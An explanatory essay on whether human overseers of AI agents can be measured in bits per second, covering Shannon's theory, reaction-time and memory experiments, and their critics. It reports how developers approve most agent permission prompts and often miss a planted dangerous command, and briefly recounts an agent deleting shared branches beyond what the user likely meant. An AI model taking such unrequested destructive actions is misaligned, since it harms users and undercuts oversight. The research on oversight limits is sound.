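# Measuring How Much Information a Human Overseer Can Handle

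## What would it mean to measure how much a person can oversee?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches what the system does and can approve, correct or stop it. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room staff oversee power plants, and software developers now oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Agents can act faster than anyone can read, so a claim like "one person can supervise ten agents" matters for staffing and safety. Checking that claim requires measuring how much one person, the overseer, can handle. Engineers have had a similar measure for telegraph lines and radio links since 1948, stated in bits per second, and the idea of applying it to people is nearly as old.

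A developer using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a simple example of an overseer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a manual mode in which the agent needs the user's approval, requested through a permission prompt, before it runs a command or changes a file. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel copy of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The text of such a command looks ordinary, so the overseer can see the fault only by comparing the command with what the user wanted.

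A developer may answer a few hundred prompts a day without being able to oversee that many. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of them. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 910 approved it while keeping up with the prompts.

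The 13.6% calls for some caution. The testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and a developer guarding a real database may well check more carefully. Anthropic also published the result while arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the test distinguishes getting through the prompts from noticing the bad one, which a count of approvals does not.

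### Volume, taskload, workload and faults caught

Volume is the easiest quantity to measure. A log file records how many prompts a developer answered or how many aircraft passed through a controller's sector, but not how hard each one was to handle.

Taskload is the demand that work places on a person, measured from outside. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) calls the number of aircraft clearly insufficient on its own as a measure of taskload in air traffic control, because the demand also depends on the complexity of the traffic, the mix of aircraft and the weather. Similarly, for the developer, forty requests to rerun the same test are a lighter load than forty different commands that touch a live database.

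Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental resources that meeting those demands takes up. This is close to a definition by Eggemeier and colleagues quoted in the review *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*. The survey *Human Mental Workload* lists more than forty definitions, and some writers use "workload" for the outside demands themselves, which is one reason the two get mixed up. The distinction matters because people adapt how they work to the demands on them. The National Research Council cites work by Sperandio from 1971 in which controllers met an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. A developer with more to review can similarly approve at a glance. Volume and taskload then go up while effort stays about the same, and the checking can become less thorough without any sign of it in the log or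 in the developer's own sense of strain.

The hit rate is the share of real faults that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the overseer wrongly stops. Because oversight exists to improve these outcomes, it makes sense to base the definition of oversight capacity on them. Oversight capacity is the most activity a person can oversee while still catching a stated share of the faults that matter.

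The definition can't be applied until someone chooses the share of faults an overseer must catch. Anthropic found that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. If the required share were 15%, the average tester's capacity would be somewhere below fifty prompts a session, but if it were 90%, the average tester would have no capacity for this kind of prompt at any session length in the study. Someone also has to decide which faults matter and track false alarms, because a developer who refused every command would catch every fault but get no work out of the agent.

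### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Bits come from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), in which the engineer Claude Shannon studied how fast a telegraph or telephone line could carry messages. He set aside what the messages meant, because an engineer has to build equipment that works for whichever message the sender picks from a set of possible messages.

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. With four equally likely possibilities, the information gained is two bits, with eight it is three, and with M it is log₂ M. A teletype machine with 32 symbols can therefore send five bits per symbol.

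When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes are worth more than common ones. The average over all outcomes is the entropy of the source:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, tails conveys 3.32 bits and heads conveys 0.15 bits. Tails comes up only a tenth of the time, so the average is 0.47 bits per toss. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the result is always known in advance.

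Entropy measures how uncertain one is before looking. To measure how much a reviewer's verdict helps, one needs the uncertainty that remains afterwards as well. Write X for whether an action is bad, Y for the verdict, and H(X | Y) for the average uncertainty about X that is left once Y is known. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose half of an agent's actions are bad, and a reviewer misjudges 10% of the good actions and 10% of the bad ones. Before the reviewer's verdict, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an action is bad. After the verdict, there is 0.47 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The reviewer has therefore supplied 0.53 bits per action.

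Accuracy of 90% yields only about half of the available information. Shannon explains this with a line that carries 1,000 equally likely binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them. The line transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the person at the far end does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line carried only noise, half of the symbols would still match by luck, as they would if the receiver flipped a coin, but no information would get through.

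As with the lucky match, a reviewer can be right without supplying information. If one action in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but supplies zero bits. At this lower rate of faults, a verdict from the more careful reviewer in the example, who is still wrong one time in ten, reduces the uncertainty per action from 0.081 bits to 0.056, a gain of about 0.025 bits. That is roughly a twentieth of the earlier figure, though the reviewer's skill has not changed, so the number of bits depends on the stream of work as well as the reviewer.

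The entropy of a verdict also sets an upper limit on the information it carries, and one can calculate this limit without knowing which actions were bad. Developers who approve 97% of commands produce verdicts with an entropy of about 0.19 bits each, so even a large number of near-automatic approvals may convey little. Anthropic found that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which raises the limit to about 0.96 bits per plan. The actual information could be far lower in both cases, since someone may, for example, reject a safe plan as a matter of taste.

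Channel capacity removes the dependence on the particular stream by taking the best case. It is the largest mutual information that any source could achieve over the channel:

C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)]

where the maximum runs over all the sources that one could feed in. For the reviewer who errs one time in ten, the maximum is 0.53 bits per action, and it occurs when exactly half of the actions are bad. At six verdicts a minute that would make a little over 3 bits a minute. No sane organisation would run an agent that misbehaves half the time, so in practice the reviewer would work well below this capacity.

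### What Shannon's theorem assumes

Capacity matters because of a theorem Shannon proved. If a source produces information at a rate no higher than the channel's capacity C, there is a way to encode its output so that it crosses the noisy channel with as few errors as one likes. Above C this is impossible, and the uncertainty left at the receiving end is at least the amount by which the rate exceeds C. Below C, errors can be driven towards zero without the transmission rate falling to zero too, which is surprising because one would expect this to require more and more repetition.

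A small code shows how this can work. Suppose a channel handles symbols in blocks of seven and either leaves a block intact or corrupts exactly one symbol, with all eight cases equally likely. The sender uses four of the seven symbols for the message and sets the other three so that certain groups of symbols always have an even sum. The receiver adds up the same groups, uses the pattern of odd and even sums to locate any wrong symbol, and flips it back. Every message arrives intact at 4/7 of a bit per symbol, which is exactly this channel's capacity. Noise in most channels is less regular, and getting close to capacity generally takes long codes, which cause a long delay while the receiver collects enough symbols to decode the message.

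The theorem assumes a known set of possible messages with known probabilities, a channel whose errors can be described statistically, and the freedom to choose the code and to wait. Few of these conditions hold for a developer at a permission prompt. Nobody can list all the commands an agent might issue, and nobody knows beforehand how often they will be harmful. Judging by the testers, the developer's error rate drifts over a session. The commands arrive in whatever form the agent's task requires, with no protection against the developer's particular lapses, and the work stops until the developer answers.

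A second look, or a second reviewer, acts as a crude error-correcting code by repeating the message. The more independent the errors in the two readings are, the more the repetition helps. A tired person who rereads a command, for example, may miss the same thing both times.

Setting meaning aside also causes trouble. If a reviewer approves every bad action and stops every good one, the mutual information is still perfect, because anyone who knew the habit could reverse the verdicts and recover the truth. A telephone engineer could fix this kind of fault with a simple device, but it would be catastrophic for the developer's database because every bad action would go through.

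Without the freedom to encode, near-perfect transmission at rate C is no longer guaranteed. Shannon remarks that if errors could vanish only as the rate fell to zero, there would be no well-defined capacity, only "a capacity for a given frequency of errors", which shrinks as the requirement gets stricter. This describes the overseer's position fairly well, and the definition of oversight capacity already takes this form because it states what share of faults the overseer must catch.

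### Why a figure in bits is still attractive

If people did have a capacity in bits per second, it would put very different jobs on one scale. Reading commands, watching a radar screen and checking a panel of alarms have no natural unit in common, and prompts per hour cannot be converted into aircraft per sector. A limit measured in bits per second in one job would also apply to others, including jobs nobody has tried yet.

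It would also let us check the claim about ten agents by division. If a person can take in C bits a second and each agent produces R bits a second that need checking, one person can supervise at most C/R agents.

The difficulty is deciding what R counts. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language fixes about half of what anyone writes, which leaves a little over 2 bits per letter. If an agent explains its next step in a hundred letters of plain English, the explanation contains roughly 235 bits. But if one step in a hundred is bad, the uncertainty about whether this one is bad is only 0.08 bits. Both are legitimate entropies, and the first is nearly three thousand times the second. An overseer may need to take in much of the explanation to judge whether the step is bad, or almost none of it, and we can't tell which from the theory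 alone.

The division also requires C to be a property of the person that stays the same when the task changes. Whether it does is an empirical question, and psychologists began measuring C within a few years of Shannon's paper.

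## How many bits per second do people process?

Psychologists in the early 1950s measured human capacity much as an engineer would test a telephone line. They chose a set of signals, presented them one at a time, recorded a person's responses, and calculated the mutual information between the signals and the responses. Because they chose the signals, they knew the entropy of the input exactly.

### Identifying tones

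In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, which means identifying a stimulus with nothing to compare it to. In one, by Irwin Pollack, listeners heard tones that differed only in pitch and identified each by its number, taking as long as they liked.

Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. With 14 equally likely tones, each tone carried log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits, but the responses conveyed only about 2.5 bits. Someone who sorted the tones into about six categories without error would convey the same amount. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitches hardly helped. A listener who could tell five high tones apart, and also five low ones, still could not reliably tell all ten apart when they were presented together.

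Experiments on other senses gave similar results: 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. Across stimuli that varied in one dimension, Miller found an average of 2.6 bits, which is enough to distinguish six or seven categories, with a range from 1.6 to 3.9 bits. He concluded that people have a small and fairly uniform capacity for such judgements, but said he couldn't explain how musicians with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 different notes.

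The limit of six or seven categories does not apply to someone reviewing commands, because commands differ in many ways at once. When Pollack and Ficks varied six properties of a tone together, listeners conveyed 7.2 bits, enough for about 150 categories. But each extra property added less than it conveyed alone. Pitch and loudness together gave 3.1 bits, although their separate figures add up to 4.8.

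All of these figures are in bits per judgement. Since the listeners had no time limit, the experiments could not show how many bits a person handles per second.

### Reacting to one of several lamps

W. E. Hick added the clock in 1952. His participants watched up to ten lamps, which lit up in random order, and pressed the key that matched each one. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps:

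RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely lamps, a is the part of the response time that doesn't depend on the number of lamps, and b is the extra time for each bit. The usual explanation for the added 1 is that the participant also has to consider the possibility that no lamp has lit up.

A year later Ray Hyman plotted reaction time directly against bits and got a straight line. For equally likely choices, his version is RT = a + b log₂ n. The slope corresponded to about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. Going from two lamps to eight raises the information from 1 bit to 3, and the two extra bits should add about 0.4 seconds. (With Hick's n + 1, the increase is 1.6 bits and about 0.3 seconds.)

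Reaction time depended on more than the number of lamps. Hyman also made some lamps light up more often than others, which lowers the entropy without removing any lamps, and average reaction times fell. Hick found that when people hurried and made errors, they transmitted less information in less time, and the results stayed on the same line relating reaction time to information. A channel with a fixed rate would produce roughly this pattern.

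The figure of 5 bits per second leaves out the fixed time a. If a is 0.2 seconds, a choice among eight lamps takes 0.8 seconds and conveys 3 bits, or 3.75 bits per second. A choice between two takes 0.4 seconds and conveys 1 bit, or 2.5 bits per second. Splitting work into many small decisions lowers the rate because every decision includes the fixed time. An approve-or-reject prompt is an extreme case, since the answer can convey at most 1 bit.

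### Aiming at a target

Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, applied the same ideas to movement. Sixteen men tapped two metal plates alternately with a stylus, as fast as they could without missing, in trials of 15 seconds. Fitts varied the width of the plates (W) and the distance between their centres (A), and gave each arrangement an index of difficulty in bits:

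ID = log₂(2A/W)

Doubling the distance adds one bit, and so does halving the width. The index is 4 bits for plates a quarter of an inch wide and 2 inches apart, and also for plates 2 inches wide and 16 inches apart. The men took 0.392 seconds per tap on the first pair and 0.388 on the second, although the second pair was eight times as far apart. Dividing 4 bits by either time gives a little over 10 bits per second.

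With the lighter of two styluses, the time per tap ranged from 0.18 to 0.73 seconds across the 16 arrangements. The rate stayed between 9.4 and 11.5 bits per second in all but the easiest arrangement, where it was 5.6. When people moved washers from one pin to another in a second task, the rate ranged from 7.5 to 10.4 bits per second. Fitts and Peterson (1964), in *Information Capacity of Discrete Motor Responses*, later tested single movements and found a correlation above 0.99 between the index and movement time. This relationship is now known as Fitts's law.

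Fitts's bits differ slightly from Hick's because they come from the precision of the movement rather than uncertainty about the choice. Someone tapping back and forth always knows which plate comes next. The measure is based on an analogy with Shannon's formula for a noisy radio channel. The rate also depends on the equipment. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a mouse, and under 0.5 for the same kind of task with a brain-computer interface.

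### The estimate of 10 bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) combined results like these with figures for typing, reading, video games and memory contests. They concluded that people operate at about 10 bits per second, whereas the senses take in about a billion.

The estimates measure throughput, the rate at which a person's responses reflect the information a task requires. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that throughput counts only differences in responses that change the outcome of the task. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. Without this restriction, throughput would have no definite value, since one could always find more bits by measuring finger movements more finely.

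An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. Zheng and Meister count 5 characters to a word and 1 bit to a character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

They treat the copying as error-free, so all the entropy of the text counts as transmitted. Meister explained the result in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by saying that the typist could produce around 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second.

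The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 1 bit per character. This is Shannon's 1951 estimate, which accounts for how a long stretch of text helps a reader guess the next letter. His 1948 estimate of a little over 2 bits, which considered only shorter stretches, would put the same typist above 20 bits per second. Treating the keyboard as 32 equally likely keys would give 50 bits per second. Zheng and Meister have good reason to reject this last figure, because typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters. Expert typists evidently rely on the predictability of English, so the calculation should not count information they could have guessed.

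Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow. To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister turn to people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor first studies the scrambled cube, then puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5. A cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, which is roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one of them takes about 65 bits:

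65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

The competitor spends about as long inspecting the cube as turning it, and Zheng and Meister take this as a sign that hand movement isn't the limit. The figure may not measure perception alone, because the competitor also has to memorise the cube during the inspection. Zheng and Meister respond with a contest in which people memorise a shuffled deck of cards and start to recall it only five minutes after first seeing it. The record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second. Having to remember for longer evidently did not lower the rate, but storing the information in memory could still be the slow step in both contests.

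### What "about 10" means

The table gives most of the rates that Zheng and Meister list.

| Activity | Bits per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | A record of 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Choice reaction | about 5 | Hick, Hyman and later experiments |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 | Placement of pieces by top players |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
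| Aimed movement | 10–12 | Best performance in Fitts's tasks |
| Blindfold Rubik's cube | 11.8 | The inspection phase of a record solve |
| Listening to English | about 13 | Recommended narration speed of 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | The inspection phase of a record |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters covered each time the eye pauses |
| Speaking | 39 | Recordings in 17 languages |
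| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | Objects named after a half-second view |

The highest figure is about ten times the lowest. Zheng and Meister say that their estimates are probably reliable to within a factor of two either way, and that this is good enough because the gap they want to explain is much larger. Behaviour uses only about one hundred-millionth of what the senses take in. Whether the rate is 5 or 50 bits per second makes little difference to a gap that large, but it could determine whether one person can supervise one agent or ten. "About 10" is best read as an order of magnitude, with the true rate probably well above 1 bit per second and well below 100.

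Reading is the entry closest to an overseer's work, but its estimate is one of the weaker ones. The eye pauses on text for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time and covers 7 to 9 letters, so Zheng and Meister get 28 to 45 characters per second and count 1 bit for each. They also mention that speed readers can triple their pace to about 700 words a minute, with worse comprehension. That implies a normal pace of about 230 words a minute, or a little under 20 characters per second, which is below the range in the table. A more serious problem is that the calculation includes no response. Unlike a typist, who has to reproduce every character, a reader can look over a whole page and take in very little. The reading figure therefore measures how fast text passes the eyes, and the reader's throughput may be much lower.

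The figure for drawings comes from a 1956 experiment by George Sziklai. Fifty people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. If each name is one of about 1,000 equally likely nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names carry 20 bits and the rate is 40 bits per second. But this rate counts only the time the drawings were visible. If a participant needed another second and a half to work out and say the two names, the rate over the whole task would be 10 bits per second.

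The same choice affects the Rubik's cube. Dividing the 65 bits by the full 12.78 seconds gives 5.1 bits per second, less than half the figure in the table. Both calculations are valid, but the table's figure measures how fast someone can take information in, while the lower figure measures how fast they can take it in and act on it, as an overseer has to.

Some of the other entries look less reliable. Zheng and Meister allow a Tetris piece up to 4 orientations and 9 locations, or 36 possibilities (about 5.2 bits), and say that the best players place 3 to 4 pieces a second. That works out to 15 to 21 bits per second, but their table gives 7. For the game StarCraft, the table gives 10 bits per second, but they calculate 16.7 in the text for the most intense moments of play. These discrepancies matter little for an order-of-magnitude claim, but they are a reason not to rely much on the ranking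 of activities.

Many of the rates also come from champions or highly practised people doing tasks that suit them. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that people rarely work at capacity in ordinary life.

Experiments on more deliberate decisions suggest a lower figure. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, then estimated capacity from the changes in accuracy. Their paper, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, puts the capacity of cognitive control, the processes that select what a person attends to and acts on, at 3 to 4 bits per second. An overseer weighing an unfamiliar command is probably more like these participants than like a typist.

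Some of the measured rates may also reflect what the task demanded instead of what the person could do. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) studied people following a moving target and separated the movements they could predict from their corrections to unexpected events. The information in the corrections, which Lam and Zénon treat as the brain's real processing rate, rose as the task became harder. If people process more when a task requires more, a rate measured on an easy task is only a lower bound on capacity.

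### Unconscious control of the body

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the survey leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

A rough calculation by Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, puts the information rate of body movement at about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions (log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits), updated 10 times a second. Paradromics has a commercial interest in high data rates, and the calculation treats the joints as independent and every position as equally likely. When a person walks, the position of one knee is a good predictor of the position of the other, so the true rate must be lower. Even if it were several times lower, it would still be far above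 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister mainly discuss a different kind of unconscious processing. They argue that the brain does not absorb a great deal of information from the images that pass before the eyes. In their example, kittens raised among vertical stripes adapt to a narrower range of orientations, and learning the new range takes only about 2 bits. This does not answer Sauerbrei's objection, which is about controlling the body from moment to moment. His objection seems right within its limits, and "10 bits per second" is a poor description of everything a nervous system does.

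It makes little difference to deliberate review, though. The signals a developer uses to sit upright contain no information about whether a command will delete the wrong files. Sauerbrei himself accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and called the argument for it "pretty airtight".

Unconscious processing could still reduce how much a reviewer has to read deliberately. The visual system discards most of what reaches the eye before a person thinks about any of it, and an experienced developer may notice that a command looks odd before working out why. However, an approve-or-reject verdict can convey at most 1 bit regardless of how the reviewer reaches it.

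The limit on conscious work also seems to apply to the whole person rather than to each task separately. When two tasks compete, people have to delay the second. Meister told Scientific American that why the brain can do only one thing at a time remains a deep mystery. A developer checking two agents would therefore have to divide their total processing rate between them, and would lose some time switching.

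## Why did psychologists come to doubt that people have a fixed channel capacity?

If people had a fixed channel capacity, each extra bit of information would add about the same amount of time to any task. Hyman's slope of about 0.2 seconds per bit seemed to measure that time. By the end of the 1950s, though, other experiments had found much smaller slopes, and in two of them the slope was close to zero.

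### Practice and natural pairings

G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades compared choices between two lights with choices among four, across 45,000 practice trials. If channel capacity were fixed, choosing among four lights should always take longer, because it involves one more bit of information. By the end of the experiment, the difference in response time had disappeared.

J. A. Leonard got a similar result in 1959 by making the task more natural. Participants rested their fingers on keys that could vibrate, and pressed whichever key they felt vibrating. They took about as long with eight keys as with two, although a choice among eight keys carries 3 bits and a choice between two carries 1.

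The slope probably reflects how much work it takes to get from a particular signal to a particular response. If it measured channel capacity, a slope of zero would mean an infinite capacity, which nobody believes.

Teichner and Krebs (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance IV*, pooled 59 studies and found the same two influences. When people named a digit aloud, their reaction times did not rise with the number of possible digits. When they pressed a numbered key instead, the times did rise, but practice made the rise smaller. The lines that Teichner and Krebs fitted give these times for pressing a key:

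| Practice | Two choices | Eight choices | Rate for the two extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials | 0.53 s | 1.11 s | 3.5 bits per second |
| 10,000 trials | 0.33 s | 0.67 s | 5.8 bits per second |

Hick's own result fits this pattern. His data came from one person with about 8,000 trials of practice, and Teichner and Krebs's formula for lights and keys, when set to 8,000 trials, reproduced his times to within 0.03 seconds. So his slope is best read as describing one task at one level of practice.

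It is less certain whether practice can remove the effect altogether. Teichner and Krebs estimated that people pressing numbered keys would need over a million trials to reach that point, but the estimate assumes a minimum reaction time of 0.2 seconds, which they chose arbitrarily. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites experiments by Hale and by Hyman in which the number of choices still affected reaction time a good deal after 5,000 and 15,000 trials.

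Practice may not explain the natural pairings either. Teichner and Krebs describe an experiment in which first-grade and third-grade children named numerals. The older children had had more practice, so the number of possible numerals should have slowed them less, but the slope was close to zero in both groups. (The results varied a lot from child to child.)

A pilot experiment in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* shows how much the pairing of lights with buttons matters, even with the same equipment. When six young adults reached for the button that a green light indicated, each extra bit added 31 milliseconds. When they had to reach for the button on the opposite side, each extra bit added 68 milliseconds. These times correspond to 32 and 15 bits per second, both far above Hyman's 5.

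Even the logarithmic slowdown has more than one explanation. With eight lamps instead of two, each lamp lights up less often, so more time has usually passed since the participant last made the matching response. The slowdown could therefore come partly from retrieving a less recently used response. Some evidence also suggests that a signal's probability alone doesn't determine response time. Broadbent and Gregory found that people responded more slowly to a signal that appeared on 75% of trials when it was one of four possible signals than when it was one of two, although it carried 0.42 bits in both cases.

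Response time also depends on whether the uncertainty lies in the signals or in the responses. Wifall separated the two in *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance*, using a task in which people saw something and answered aloud, and found that uncertainty about the response accounted for most of the effect. A developer at a permission prompt faces an enormous range of commands but has only two responses, so a slope from a lamp-and-key experiment may be of very little use in predicting how long the developer needs.

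### Memory holds chunks

In the same 1956 paper that reviewed the experiments on absolute judgement, Miller pointed out that memory doesn't hold a fixed number of bits either. If it did, people should remember many items that carry little information each, or a few that carry a lot. He cited an experiment in which people could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits in total, or about five words drawn from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each and 50 in total.

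Memory span was much closer to constant when Miller measured it in meaningful units, which he called chunks, than in bits. A word is one chunk to someone who knows it, however many other words could have appeared in its place.

Chunks also depend on what a person has learned. Sidney Smith, a psychologist whose work Miller described, could repeat about 12 octal digits (the digits 0 to 7). He then practised grouping binary digits into larger units, such as turning three binary digits into one octal digit. With that scheme he could repeat 36 binary digits, and with larger groups about 40. Each octal digit carries 3 bits, so his memory in bits had roughly tripled while the number of chunks stayed the same.

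The same applies to reading code. An experienced developer may take in a standard ten-line routine as one chunk, while a beginner has to hold each line separately. Counting the bits in the routine would give the same figure for both.

### The rate depends on the probabilities assumed

Another difficulty, which already came up with typing, is that the number of bits in a text depends on how well we assume people can predict it.

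The figure of 39 bits per second for speech in Zheng and Meister's list, for example, comes from recordings of people reading aloud, and its calculation uses very little context to predict each syllable. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, measured 13.2 bits per second in English conversation, using a language model that predicted each word from the preceding 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than half a minute of talk.

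Bergey and DeDeo attribute the gap to context. Their example is the word "protein", which is rare in general but easy to predict after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". Suppose the word has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on its own and 1 in 4 in that sentence. It then carries 13.3 bits on its own and 2 bits in the sentence, though it sounds the same and takes the same time to say.

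The two studies also measured different kinds of speech, so context may not explain the whole gap. Conversation contains a lot of filler, and "uh", "um" and "like" alone made up 6% of the words in the recordings that Bergey and DeDeo used. Their figure may be too high, because a human listener can use gestures and shared history that the language model lacked, or too low, because a listener whose attention drifts may predict worse than the model.

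Using one of these figures instead of the other would triple the calculated number of agents a person can supervise, even though the person's ability would be the same.

Bits are also not a good measure of effort, even when context is used well. Bergey and DeDeo compare "John threw out the trash" with "John threw the trash out". People find the first easier to process, even if the two are equally probable and so carry the same information. Bergey and DeDeo also imagine a teacher telling a student they got an F. The context may make the "F" almost certain, so it carries hardly any bits, but the teacher will probably stop and check before saying it because a mistake would be serious. Similarly, an overseer needs to stop and check a routine-looking command that could wipe a database.

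*Human information processing in complex networks* (Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether researchers can use the true probabilities and ignore what people expect, even if the number of bits depends on those expectations. Participants saw a sequence of 1,500 patterns of squares and pressed the keys matching each one. Each pattern was linked to certain others in a network, and the next pattern was chosen at random from these.

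When the number of links varied, each additional bit added 32 milliseconds to the reaction time, much as Hyman would have expected, though with a far smaller slope. Lynn and colleagues then gave every pattern exactly four links, so every step carried log₂ 4 = 2 bits. People still reacted more slowly when the sequence crossed from one tightly linked cluster of patterns to another, and they were faster overall on a network with clusters than on random networks with the same entropy.

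Their explanation is that people learn the network imperfectly. They blur together steps that occur close in time, so they come to expect patterns from the same cluster and are surprised by the others. If P is the true set of probabilities and P̂ is what the person expects, the average information as the person perceives it is:

perceived information = entropy of P + D(P‖P̂)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits caused by wrong expectations. It is zero only when the expectations are exactly right. Suppose that four patterns are equally likely to come next, but someone expects three of them with probability 0.3 each and the fourth with probability 0.1. The entropy is 2 bits and the perceived information is about 2.13 bits, so the divergence is about 0.13 bits.

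Lynn and colleagues estimated that 10% of participants had accurate expectations, 21% had expectations with no resemblance to the network, and most were in between. The same sequence therefore contained different amounts of information for different people. In a laboratory, researchers can correct for this by estimating each person's expectations from their reaction times. This would be much harder with a reviewer reading whatever an agent produces.

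### Luce's and Laming's arguments

By 2003, when the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce looked back on information theory, it had largely disappeared from psychology apart from the word "bit". Luce had attended the MIT seminars in the early 1950s where much of the enthusiasm for the theory started, and he thought psychologists had good reasons to abandon it. Shannon also considered applications outside communication suspect, as he said in 1961 according to the engineer Myron Tribus.

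Luce mainly argued that information theory treats the possible messages as interchangeable labels. That suits a telephone engineer, who can swap one code for another without affecting anything. But the stimuli in a psychological experiment usually have a structure, such as an order from quiet to loud, which affects how people respond.

Donald Laming's *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010) reproduces an experiment in which listeners identified ten tones that differed only in loudness, in steps of 2 decibels. Of 1,720 answers, 898 were right, and 702 of the 822 wrong answers were off by one step. The mutual information between the tones and the answers was 1.65 bits. Scrambling the ten labels on the answers, so that "76 decibels" became "86", "70" became "80", and so on, would turn most near misses into large errors. The mutual information would still be 1.65 bits, because the calculation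 doesn't use the distance between tones.

Luce also pointed out that people's judgment of a tone depends partly on the previous tone and what they said about it. This dependence is strong when the two tones are close together and weak when they are far apart. A channel with ordinary random noise would not behave this way.

He allowed one exception, for tasks with only two possibilities, such as deciding whether a faint tone was present, because they have hardly any structure to ignore. This exception probably covers scoring a reviewer's verdicts on whether commands are safe, but the commands still resemble each other in ways that affect which ones the reviewer confuses.

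Laming's criticism carries some extra weight because he had once used information theory himself, in a 1968 book on choice reaction times. He later wrote of the book's approach, "This idea does not work." His objection to Hick's law is that, under Shannon's theorem, reaching a channel's capacity generally requires encoding long strings of signals together, but a participant in a reaction-time experiment gets one signal at a time and has to answer it before the next arrives.

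People would also be bad at the waiting that such a code requires. Laming tabulates experiments in which participants answered either the current signal or one from a few steps earlier. Students were right 100% of the time with the current signal, 98.8% with the signal one step back, and 69.8% with the signal three steps back. A group of sailors was right only 55% of the time at three steps back.

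He also argues that data are absolute but information is always about a question, which in statistics means two hypotheses that one wants to tell apart. The same data contain different amounts of information for different pairs of hypotheses. This is why R, the rate at which an agent produces information that needs checking, was so hard to pin down, because it depends on whether the question is about the agent's words or about harm.

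Shannon's theory also doesn't account for stakes. Losing one bit about a typing error counts the same as losing one bit about a deleted database. In *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, Nelson attributes the decline partly to the difficulty of measuring how uncertain people feel, and partly to the difficulty of connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are.

Laming thought information theory could still show where a person loses information between signal and response, without anyone needing to know how the brain works. This use treats bits as a way to analyse performance in a particular experiment, and doesn't require people to have the same capacity from one task to another.

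### What the capacity estimates measured

The estimates of capacity for identifying tones also have problems. They come from a method that W. R. Garner and Harold Hake introduced in 1951, which calculates mutual information from a table of counts with a row for each stimulus and a column for each response. This method produced the figure of 1.65 bits for the ten loudnesses.

With too few trials, the method gives figures that are too high, because chance patterns in the table look like information. For a table with r rows and c columns and N trials, a standard approximation for the excess is:

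excess ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Someone who answered at random to ten tones would appear to convey roughly 0.6 bits after 100 trials, though the true figure is zero. More trials largely solve this problem, and with 1,720 the excess is only about 0.03 bits. Pooling several people's answers to get more data creates the opposite error, an underestimate, because people make different mistakes and their combined answers look noisier than any one person's.

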